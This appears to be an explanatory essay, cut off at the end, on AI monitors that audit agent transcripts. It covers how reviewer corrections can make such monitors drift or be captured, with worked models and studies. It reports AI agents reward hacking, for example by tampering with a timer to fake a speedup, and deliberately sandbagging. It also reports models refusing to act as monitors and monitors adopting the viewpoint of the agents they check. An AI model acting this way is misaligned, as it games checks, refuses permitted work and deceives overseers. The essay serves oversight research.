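# Drift and capture in AI auditors that human reviewers keep retuning

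## How reviewers' corrections change a monitor

A monitor is a model that reads records of conduct and flags those that appear to break a rule. Banks use monitors to check card payments, social networks use them to check posts, and AI developers use them to check the logs of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by writing code and operating software. A monitor that checks the behaviour of other AI systems is an AI auditor. A flag is usually only a suspicion, so a person reviews the case and confirms or overturns the flag. The company then uses those decisions to change the monitor.

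In 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, which was too much for people to read alone. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR handed much of the analysis to AI models, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and then warned that one of those models often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was checking. The models that do the auditing therefore need to be checked as well.

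Feeding reviewers' corrections back into a monitor is often useful and can make it more accurate. But the reviewers also have to work through the monitor's flags, and some answer to managers who would prefer fewer. The same feedback can gradually shift the monitor's standard without anyone deciding to change it, or give control of that standard to the people the monitor was meant to check. Telling these outcomes apart requires looking closely at what a single correction does.

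### One case through the loop

Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that solves contest problems, and its program contains ready-made answers to two problems the agent recognised. An AI monitor reads the transcript and gives it a suspicion score of 7 out of 10. The company's threshold for flagging a transcript is 6, so this one goes into a reviewer's queue with a sentence or two of reasons. The reviewer notices that the agent disclosed the ready-made answers and that the task did not forbid them, and overturns the flag. The verdict goes into a log, but this doesn't change the monitor. The monitor changes when a person or a script uses the log to retune it, either so that the next transcript of this type scores 5 or by raising the threshold above 7.

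One reviewer might reject a flag that another would confirm. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three AI personas judge the same 125 agent actions. The cautious persona called 45 of the actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. These were language models playing parts, so the gap between real reviewers may be smaller or larger. Still, a monitor tuned to the pragmatic persona's corrections would enforce a different rule from one tuned to the cautious persona's.

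Some of a monitor's mistakes never reach the log. METR describes an agent that was told to make a piece of code run faster. The agent instead tampered with the clock so that the scoring program would register a thousandth of the actual time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and described the work as valid optimisation. METR caught the cheating because it had also searched by other means, such as anomalous scores and keyword searches, and had people read what turned up. A company that reviews only flagged transcripts would have had no reason to open this one, so it would never have corrected the monitor. This gap in the data is called selective labels.

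The reviewer judged the innocent contest program to be a false positive, a flag on a case that is not a violation. The clock was a false negative, a violation that the monitor did not flag. Recall is the share of real violations that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flags that are real violations. The base rate is the share of all cases that are violations. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, which can be far larger.

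### Threshold, wording, weights

The simplest way to retune a monitor is to move its threshold, which changes how many scores count without changing the scores themselves. The right threshold depends on how bad each type of error is, and someone has to decide that. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for asking a person about a safe one. With those penalties, on a deliberately hard set of cases, the policy with the lowest total penalty sends almost everything to a human. Turan points out that the 50-to-1 ratio is a choice and that a smaller one would change the result. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which deals with content moderation, bases the cost of human review on reviewers' hourly pay and chooses the threshold using held-out data. Moving the threshold can also have little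 effect. METR found that most of its monitors rarely used the middle of the ten-point scale, so moving the threshold from 4 to 7 would change few decisions.

A company can also edit the monitor's prompt or its rubric, the written criteria it uses to decide cases. Adding one sentence, "do not flag ready-made answers that the agent discloses", would settle the contest case and every case like it, including those where the agent discloses only to cover for misconduct. The advantage is that anyone can read the change afterwards.

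Retraining uses the corrections as examples to change the model's internal weights, and it leaves no comparably readable record. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 153,581 examples of good and bad conduct. The model improved mainly on types of misbehaviour that resembled the training data. This is a problem for a monitor that learns from its own flags, because its log contains many of the violations it already catches and almost none of those it misses.

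### A loop small enough to inspect

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a plug-in for coding assistants that has the whole loop in miniature. It watches for what Wang calls persona drift: the assistant forgets a standing instruction or repeats a mistake the user has already pointed out. (That is drift in the assistant. Drift in a monitor is a different matter, which comes up below.) Compass compares each prompt the user types with two lists of short sentences. One list describes good habits. The other describes known mistakes, for example seeing that a service is active and assuming that the deployment succeeded. Software turns each sentence into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike they are. Compass takes a weighted average of the three best matches on each list and subtracts:

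$$\text{drift score} = \text{similarity to good habits} - \text{similarity to known mistakes}$$

A score below −0.032 raises an alert, and so does a similarity of 0.538 or more to any single mistake.

Each alert goes into a log with an identifier, and the user can mark it "tp" (true positive) or "fp" (false positive). A retrain command then adjusts the weight of the mistake sentence that triggered the alert, multiplying it by 0.7 for each false positive and 1.1 for each true positive, while keeping the weight between 0.05 and 2.0. It also adds the prompt behind each false positive to the list of good habits, and the prompt behind each true positive to the list of mistakes.

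Each false mark multiplies a mistake sentence's weight by 0.7, and each true mark multiplies it by 1.1. After one false mark and three true ones, the weight is about 93% of its original value, so it takes four true marks to offset one false mark. A mistake sentence keeps its weight only if roughly 79% of its marked alerts are true. If six in seven alerts are false, seven marks reduce the weight to 13% of the original, even when the user marks every alert correctly.

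Before a new version of the monitor takes over, Compass runs the old and new versions on 100 test prompts and compares their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is a coin toss). It accepts the new version only if AUC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if AUC falls by more than 0.01, and labels anything in between marginal. This check is a good idea, but it has two weaknesses. AUC measures only ranking, so a version that ranks slightly better would pass even if it moved most scores out of the range that triggers alerts. The test prompts are also contaminated, because Wang reworded ten of the detector's errors on them and added the results to the list of mistakes. AUC on those prompts is 0.92, against 0.83 on prompts from real sessions. Wang acknowledges the contamination, and also acknowledges not having measured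 at scale yet whether users will mark alerts at all. Compass therefore shows how a user's mark changes a monitor, but it doesn't show the effect of a year of marks.

Some tools treat inaction as feedback, even when no reviewer has marked a warning as wrong. *Feedback calibration*, part of the documentation for a code-analysis program called drift, describes a setting that counts a warning nobody fixes within 60 days as weak evidence of a false positive. But the warning may have gone unfixed because everyone was busy.

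### What AI auditors catch

In October 2025 METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) because it had begun to rely on AI auditors and had no cases with known answers to test them on. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 benign and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. METR presumes the other 8,229 are benign but expects about 6% of those labels (nearly 500 transcripts) to be wrong, so it tested monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

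The two most important behaviours in MALT are reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the task in an unintended way, and sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking. It found no natural examples of the more serious forms of sandbagging, so it told a model to sabotage its tasks and had a second model remove mentions of those instructions from the reasoning. The monitor read each transcript in chunks and returned a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose that rate because it produced about as many false alarms as its staff could read during an evaluation.

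Hall and Thompson reran the test a year later. They kept two of METR's monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, added the newer GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and barely changed the prompt, to keep the results comparable. Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to act as monitors, though Hall and Thompson suspect they would have agreed if the prompt had been reworded. The rerun also included a second dataset, of risky actions agents had taken for real users. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, puts GPT-5 at 98% on reward hacking. GPT-5 had also been METR's best monitor, so the improvement from 87% did not come from a newer model, and much of it may be noise because there were so few natural examples.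 Detection of sandbagging hardly improved over the year.

The harder Hall and Thompson pushed the auditors to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible approach when it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is on average.

### Ten thousand transcripts

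Both parts of that conclusion follow from an example in which a monitor checks 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which are violations. The monitor has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, close to the sandbagging results above.

| | Violation | Not a violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Reviewers receive 575 flags and 80 of them are real, so precision is about 14%. The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, apply to monitors of this sort, is

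$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

where π is the base rate. Nearly everything hangs on π. On MALT's reviewed transcripts, with about 1,500 sandbagging runs against 1,000 benign ones, a monitor with these error rates would have a precision of about 96%. METR warns that the mix in MALT says nothing about how often the behaviours really occur. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven published evaluations of agent monitors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. When they set the share at 2%, one respectable-looking detector (AUC 0.879) raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses the psychologists' name for the mistake of overlooking this, the base-rate fallacy.

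Problems may be even rarer in real monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of runs, many of them deliberate tests, according to IT Brief UK. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports on an easier case, a detector for agents that wrongly announce success. When the top 10% of runs were flagged, the detector caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes.

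Averages can still be estimated because known errors can be subtracted. The monitor in the example flags 5.75% of transcripts. If its recall is known to be 80% and its false-positive rate 5%, the base rate is (5.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 1%. This calculation doesn't require knowing which flags were correct, but it is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were actually 5.5%, the same flags would imply a base rate of about a third of one percent. The calculation also holds only for the monitor whose error rates were measured. If reviewers retune it, subtracting the old errors gives a wrong answer, with no outward sign that anything is wrong.

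### Why reviewers want fewer flags

Reviewers see only the flagged transcripts, which are the top row of the table. At ten minutes a case, they need about 96 hours to review all 575, and they spend more than 82 of those hours on innocent transcripts. Even if they never err, 495 of their 575 verdicts correct the monitor for flagging too much. None can correct it for flagging too little, because the 20 missed violations are among the 9,425 transcripts that nobody opened.

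Now suppose the company raises the threshold, which cuts the false-positive rate to 1% and recall to 60%. Reviewers get 159 flags, 60 of them real. Precision has risen from 14% to 38%, and the workload has fallen by almost three quarters. Everything reviewers can see in the queue has improved, but the number of missed violations has doubled from 20 to 40, and nobody can see that increase. Whether further rounds of retuning make this worse or let it settle is a question for mathematical models. The trade-off is hard to avoid by choosing a different model. Yang and colleagues tested 22 models as monitors and found a consistent tension between missing fewer violations and raising fewer false alarms.

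There can be good safety reasons to want fewer flags, however. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. When all 125 actions went to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of the actions were sent. Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and no human took part. But if real reviewers tire in a similar way, some cuts in flags make the whole system safer.

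Other people also want the monitor to raise fewer flags, such as a team whose product launch is waiting on a review or an executive who would have to report the confirmed ones. They may ask for the same change a tired reviewer would ask for, and give the same reason.

### Recalibration, drift or capture

Neither the flag count nor precision in the queue shows whether a change was good or bad. Abbasi and colleagues moved the precision of one unchanged detector between 0.039 and 0.117 by varying only how many of the harmless cases were tricky. A reference set can help, which is a set of cases with carefully settled labels that stays out of the retuning.

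Recalibration is justified when it responds to a change in circumstances or a demonstrated error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends it after material changes to the agents, their tools, the rubric or the workload, and advises comparing human and monitor verdicts separately for each monitor version and risk level. Running the old and new versions on the same reference set tests the change. False positives should fall while recall holds. If recall falls too, the person responsible for the rule should have said beforehand how much of a loss was acceptable, and why. Raising the threshold in the example might meet this standard, but only if someone had disclosed the 20 extra misses before the change was agreed.

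Drift is a gradual, unintended change in what the monitor or its reviewers treat as a violation. A company can test for it by slipping cases settled a year ago in among today's and checking whether they get the same verdicts. If the contest program with its ready-made answers was a violation last December and is acceptable now, and no dated decision records the change, the standard has drifted. This test works only if the old labels are kept unchanged. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system in which human feedback updates the reference labels along with the judge. Updating the labels is reasonable, but if the company discards the earlier copy, it no longer has a fixed standard for measuring drift.

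Capture means that those under scrutiny, or those who profit from fewer flags, have gained influence over the standard. The test for drift can miss capture because a captured standard may be deliberate, well documented and stable. Detecting it requires asking who requested the change and who benefits, then having people with no stake in the answer review a sample of overturned flags and unflagged cases. Ordinary disagreement should run in both directions, while capture should produce errors that lean towards leniency, most strongly where the party under review has the most influence over the reviewers, the reference labels or the penalties assigned to errors. If the company whose agents are being audited can set the penalty for a missed catastrophe at 5 instead of 50, the threshold for flagging will rise even though every later calculation is correct.

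## What mathematical models predict about repeated retuning

In the example above, a single increase in the threshold doubled missed violations from 20 to 40. Companies retune a monitor many times, and each version determines which cases reviewers see before the next retuning. A small error in one round can therefore affect the data for every later round.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this kind of gap in the data its name. One of the paper's examples is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so the records contain no outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail. The cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, so a model that does well on them may do badly on the rest.

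Because reviewers see only the programs a monitor flags, some of its mistakes are much harder to undo than others. If the monitor wrongly starts to flag harmless programs that read the system clock, reviewers can overturn those flags, and the next retuning can repair the error. But if a reviewer wrongly overturns a flag on a program that tampers with the clock, and the monitor learns to give such programs a low score, no reviewer will see the next one and correct the score.

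The gap also biases comparisons between an old version of a monitor and a new one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company's records of small loans. Where a model was stricter than the loan officers, the records showed whether the borrowers it would have refused had defaulted. Where the model was more lenient, no loan had been made, so the records couldn't show whether the borrower would have defaulted. In monitoring, only the flagged cases get labels. The log can therefore show what a company would lose by dropping some of its flags, if the verdicts are right, but not what a monitor that flags more would catch.

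An AI auditor can miss a large share of cases even when nearly all its flags are correct. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an AI labeller flagged job postings that offered remote work. About 95% of its flags were correct, but it missed 55% of the remote postings.

### Ten rounds of retuning

Suppose the company checks 10,000 new transcripts each round, 100 of which are violations. It starts with the monitor that has 80% recall and raises 495 false flags. In every round, reviewers wrongly overturn 5% of the flags on real violations, and the monitor permanently stops flagging cases like those. The reviewers also correctly overturn false flags, and retuning on those corrections cuts the number of false flags by 30%. These percentages are made up.

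In the first round reviewers wrongly overturn 4 of the 80 real flags, so the monitor catches 76 violations in the next batch. They then overturn 5% of those 76, which leaves about 72. Each round keeps 95% of what was left, so after *t* rounds

$$\text{recall}_t = 0.80 \times 0.95^t$$

The false flags shrink in the same way, to 495 × 0.70^*t*. Since each batch contains 100 violations, the monitor raises 80 × 0.95^*t* real flags, and

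$$\text{precision}_t = \frac{80 \times 0.95^t}{80 \times 0.95^t + 495 \times 0.70^t}$$

| Rounds of retuning | Real flags | False flags | Missed violations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 495 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 76 | 347 | 24 | 18% |
| 3 | 69 | 170 | 31 | 29% |
| 5 | 62 | 83 | 38 | 43% |
| 10 | 48 | 14 | 52 | 77% |

After ten rounds, recall has fallen from 80% to about 48%, while precision has risen from 14% to about 77%. The queue has shrunk from 575 cases to 62, which cuts reviewing time from 96 hours to about 10 at ten minutes a case. Precision rises because each round keeps 95% of the real flags but only 70% of the false ones, so the ratio of real to false flags grows by a factor of about 1.36. Precision will keep rising as long as false flags disappear faster than real ones, no matter how many violations the monitor stops flagging.

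One number in the log does get worse. Reviewers confirm 76 violations in the first batch and only about 46 in the batch after the tenth retuning. But if the company still believes that recall is 80%, it will mistake this drop for a 40% fall in misconduct, when the agents have not changed at all.

The formula also gives the same result whether the 5% are honest mistakes (drift) or favours to a team with a product to launch (capture), and the logs can be identical in both cases.

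### Changing the assumptions

The word "permanently" does most of the damage. Suppose instead that the company learns of some missed violations by other means, such as complaints from users, and that each round it restores a share *r* of what the monitor was missing. Writing *R* for recall,

$$R_{t+1} = 0.95\,R_t + r\,(1 - R_t), \qquad R^* = \frac{r}{r + 0.05}$$

where *R\** is the level at which recall settles. If the company recovers 5% of its misses each round, recall settles at 50%. To stay at 80% it must recover 20% of them, or 4 of the original 20. That sounds easy, but those 20 are scattered among 9,425 unflagged transcripts. Finding four of them by reading at random would take about 1,900 transcripts, more than three times the original queue.

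The example also assumes that each wrong correction makes the monitor miss one more case per batch. A sentence added to a prompt could make it miss far more. If each wrong correction made it miss two similar cases, recall after ten rounds would be 28%. If half of the wrong corrections had no lasting effect, recall would be 62%.

Another assumption is that reviewers keep making mistakes at the same rate on the violations that remain, which may well be wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 80 violations the monitor catches are borderline, and that reviewers overturn a fifth of those but always confirm the other 60. The first round looks the same, since a fifth of 20 is 4. But after ten rounds recall is 62%, and it never falls below 60%. This average is much better, but it hides how few borderline cases the monitor now catches, only about two of the 20.

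The example assumes that the 30% cut in false flags does not itself reduce real flags. This is unlikely in practice, because some violations look a lot like innocent cases. If learning to ignore innocent cases made the monitor lose another 2% of its real flags each round, recall would end at 39%. If retuning did not cut false flags at all, precision would fall to about 9%, a drop that someone would probably notice.

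Finally, the example holds the base rate at 1%. A different base rate would change precision but not the formula for recall.

### When reviewers believe the monitor too readily

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and confirm flags on innocent cases. The monitor then learns to flag more cases like those and becomes too strict. If false flags grew by 10% a round instead of shrinking, they would rise from 495 to about 1,284 after ten rounds. Precision would fall to about 6% even if recall stayed at 80%. But reviewers who believed most of the flags would record them as real, so precision calculated from the log would be high.

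Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a loop of this kind with a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If doctors believe a wrong prediction of death, they may offer palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies, which makes the prediction look correct in the record. Adam and colleagues took the records of 31,269 patients, about 10% of whom had died, and changed a survivor's label to "died" whenever the model wrongly predicted death and a simulated doctor trusted it. They then retrained the model on the altered labels and repeated the process.

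In one test, Adam and colleagues started a simple statistical model at a false-positive rate of 20%. When the simulated doctors always trusted the model, the rate climbed with each update, even though the researchers reset the threshold every time to bring it back to 20%. The resets failed because the data used to set the threshold included the false labels. AUC stayed roughly flat because the model still ranked patients by risk in about the same order. Compass, the plug-in for coding assistants, accepts or rejects a new version of its monitor on AUC alone, so it could accept a version that has drifted in this way.

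In the simulation, a model retrained on newer data did much better than one left unchanged since 1997 when the labels were clean, but worse when the feedback loop was switched on. The deterioration was slower when doctors trusted the model less often.

The remedy that worked best was to retrain only on cases the model had not flagged, which worked almost as well as removing only the false labels. Hospitals can retrain this way because they also learn what happened to the patients the model did not flag. A company that reviews only flagged transcripts would have no data left to retrain on.

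In a follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) state that the results hold symmetrically when false negatives corrupt the labels, which is closer to the ten-round example. They also found that keeping the old, clean data helps a great deal. Frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones when they kept it, but were clearly worse when they discarded older data as they went. Automatic methods for finding the corrupted labels did poorly, and none beat chance on a set of credit records.

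Adam and colleagues describe their 2020 simulation, which did not affect any patient's care, as a worst-case analysis. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci (2025) examines retraining after a model had entered clinical practice and suggests that removing outcomes the deployment may have confounded could reduce the contamination.

### When bias stays bounded

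*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a condition under which retraining a model partly on its own output does only limited damage. The first model is trained on labels from people. Each round then adds *m* new examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the latest model, and a new model is trained on everything collected so far. The paper tracks bias by comparing any average of interest over the model's labels, such as the share of photographs of cooks labelled as women, with the same average over the labels people would give.

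Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ, on average, from the bias already in its training data. If δ doesn't grow as the data accumulate, Taori and Hashimoto prove that, however many rounds follow,

$$\text{bias of the model} \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

To derive the bound, let *b* be the bias of the training data once it has stopped changing. People supply a share *m*/(*m*+*k*) of the new examples, with no bias, and the model supplies the rest, with a bias of at most *b* + δ. In the worst case, *b* equals *k*/(*m*+*k*) times (*b* + δ), which gives *b* = (*k*/*m*)δ. Adding the δ that training contributes gives the bound. The limit is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new examples and 5δ if it supplies 80%, and there is no limit if it supplies all of them.

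Whether δ is small depends on how the model handles uncertainty. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. If the model always picks the more likely label, it will label everyone a nurse, and the next training set will contain too many nurses. If it instead labels a random two-thirds of the pictures "nurse", the proportion stays right, although more individual pictures are mislabeled.

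One experiment used a large set of small images, adjusted so that half showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the data grew from 50,000 images to 500,000. The share of images that the model called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. The model also became more accurate overall because it had more data.

A second experiment went much worse. Taori and Hashimoto used photographs of activities for which 70% of the human labels were "female". The first model labeled 90% of them "female", so δ was already about 20 points, and the bound of five times δ was too large to rule anything out. After 16 rounds the model labeled 97% "female". Fresh human labels can't do much to correct a model that exaggerates the patterns it learns, and having people label half of the new pictures instead of a fifth only lowered the figure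 to 95%.

The bound also depends on where the human labels come from. In Taori and Hashimoto's model, people label a random selection of cases, and their labels define the right answer. A monitor's reviewers see only the cases it flags, so *m* is zero for the unflagged cases and the bound offers no protection there.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can go wrong when outcomes are known only for accepted cases. In its simplest example, translated into lending, every applicant would repay, but the lender's model accepts only one type of applicant, who make up a tenth of the total. The lender sees repayments only from that group, so retraining makes the model as confident as its settings allow in a rule that rejects 90% of good customers. With complete labels, a single retraining would have led the model to accept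 everyone. The applicants' behaviour never changes in this example, so the missing labels alone cause the failure.

Valdrighi and colleagues also set out an older stability condition, due to Perdomo and colleagues, for cases where people do react to the model. With complete labels, repeated retraining settles down if

$$\frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

Here ε measures how far the population shifts when the model changes, β measures how sensitive training is to such a shift, and γ measures how firmly the data determine the model. If the ratio is one half, each retraining at least halves the distance to the model where the process settles. The condition requires some technical assumptions about the training. It guarantees only that the model will stop changing, and the ten-round loop would also stop changing eventually, at a recall of zero.

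One remedy is to make pessimistic assumptions about unobserved outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues assume a range for how likely each rejected applicant is to repay, and train the model against the worst case within it. At each retraining, this keeps the model within a calculable distance of one trained on complete labels, and in a simulated lending market it came close to matching that model. A narrower range gives a stronger guarantee, so the lender still needs some information about the applicants it rejects.

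The results of retraining also depend on how a company picks the examples. *PinSieve* (2026) reports that, in tests on past data from a content-quality checking system, retraining on the model's own errors collapsed under selective feedback, while retraining on randomly selected examples did better than no retraining.

### Looking where the last violations were

Some companies may also use past flags to decide which teams or types of task to check most closely. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the same decision in police work. The model has one officer, two districts and an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols that district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely.

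If a visit to one district turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to the other 11%, the share of patrols going to the second district tends to 100%. If the rates are equal, the long-run split is random, and the officer never learns that the districts are the same. In that case, if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Both results occur even though the officer records every visit correctly.

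Crime reports from residents make a large difference because they arrive no matter where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues conclude that these reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it. For the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, their formula sends about 46.4% of patrols to the quieter district when reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, although that district should get 47.6%. The error grows when the districts differ more. In their example from Oakland, the busier of two districts should get 61% of patrols, but the same formula gives it about 66%. These figures assume that residents report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues say is doubtful. For an AI auditor, user complaints might serve the same purpose, as long as the monitor has no influence over who complains.

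Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If the officer spends 90% of days in one district, the corrected model discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. In simulations using estimates of drug use in Oakland, the uncorrected urn sent every patrol to the busiest district, while the corrected one settled near the true proportions.

The correction works because the officer still visits both districts sometimes. A monitor with a fixed threshold never sends a low-scoring case to a reviewer, and reweighting can't recover information from cases that nobody examined. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses the same problem in a system that filters its own options and recommends checking some of the rejected ones at a rate that doesn't depend on their scores.

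People who know how a monitor works may change what they do, unlike the districts in the urn model, which don't react to patrols. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, model applicants who adjust themselves to suit the latest version of a selection model, which is then retrained mostly on its own decisions. They prove that, under their assumptions, the acceptance rate rises every round and approaches 100% if human labels are scarce enough. In their simulations, it approached 100% with 100 human labels for every 2,000 from the model.

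For a monitor, accepting a transcript means not flagging it. Xie and Zhang assume that applicants actually improve, so some of the extra acceptances are deserved. An AI agent that only learned to write more innocent-looking transcripts would not deserve its extra acceptances. They find that, under certain conditions, the gap between the acceptance rate and the share of applicants who are qualified keeps growing if the human labellers are too generous. Having the model assign labels at random, in proportion to its estimated probabilities, stabilises the process for the same reason that it helped with the nurses and doctors.

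### Reviewers who don't stay at 5%

The reviewers in these models are very simple. In the ten-round example, they have a fixed error rate. Taori and Hashimoto treat human labels as correct. In Adam and colleagues' work, doctors trust the model with a fixed probability or, in one version, with a probability that falls as the model's false-positive rate rises. That version slowed the deterioration for one type of model but not for another.

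Real reviewers' error rates may change as the mix of flags changes. In the ten-round example, about six in seven flags are false at the start and about three in four are real by the end, so reviewers would go from rejecting most flags to confirming most of them. If this made them more careless with real violations, and their error rate on those rose by one percentage point each round from 5%, recall would end at 29% instead of 48%. If practice made them better, and the rate fell by half a point each round, recall would end at 60%.

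Reviewers may also read the monitor's score and reasons before they decide. Adam and colleagues warn in their follow-up that clinicians who have seen a prediction may be biased by it, and suggest recording some opinions beforehand. A simulation can include such an effect only if experiments on people have already measured its size and direction.

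## Experiments on people who judge long streams of cases

In the ten-round example, reviewers had a fixed error rate. Psychologists have found that people's standards often shift when the thing they are looking for becomes rarer or more common. In some experiments people become stricter as targets get rarer, and in others they become more lenient.

### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

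Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, each for half a second, and asked whether each one was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the rest, that share started to fall after 200 dots and stayed at 6% from the 351st dot onwards. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling shades "blue" that they had rejected at the start. The other students' answers hardly changed.

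The same thing happened with 800 computer-generated faces, where students saw a threat in more of the ambiguous faces as threatening ones became rarer. A third task comes closest to a reviewer's work. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals, which other people had already rated. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reaction when it causes itching. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

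Levari and colleagues tested warnings and payment only on the dots. Telling students that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent the shift. Neither did asking them to judge the same dot the same way each time, or offering a $10 bonus to the five most consistent students. The estimated effect was about 30% smaller with the bonus than with no instruction, but it was larger with the instruction alone than with none, so the difference is hard to interpret. The incentive was also weak, since students had only a small chance of winning $10.

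### Rare targets that people miss

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported a seemingly opposite result in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, published in *Nature*. People searched for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

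One possible reason is that people become worse at telling targets from harmless items. Another is that they want more evidence before they say yes. Psychologists separate the two with a pair of formulas. Let *H* be the share of real targets that a person reports and *F* the share of harmless cases that the person wrongly reports. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

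$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here *d′* measures how well the person tells targets from the rest, and *c* measures their reluctance to say yes. *d′* falls when a reviewer stops paying attention, and *c* changes when their standard moves.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets (*d′*). The average is probably too high, though the direction of the effect is much less in doubt. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

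Trained professionals also miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of all cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

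The radiologists also raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Putting all four rates into the formulas gives a *c* about 0.44 higher in the clinic. But *d′* was also lower there, roughly 1.4 compared with 1.8 in the laboratory, so rarity may not be the only cause. Radiologists in the clinic were doing their ordinary job, while those in the laboratory knew they were in a study.

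A shift of 0.44 toward rejecting flags, with the same *d′*, would make reviewers in the ten-round loop wrongly overturn about 11% of real flags instead of 5%. Recall after ten rounds would then be about 24% instead of 48%.

People may be most likely to miss the rarest types of target. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches by people playing an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who confirms nearly every case of reward hacking might therefore still overlook the one case of sabotage.

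### Whether people learn of their mistakes

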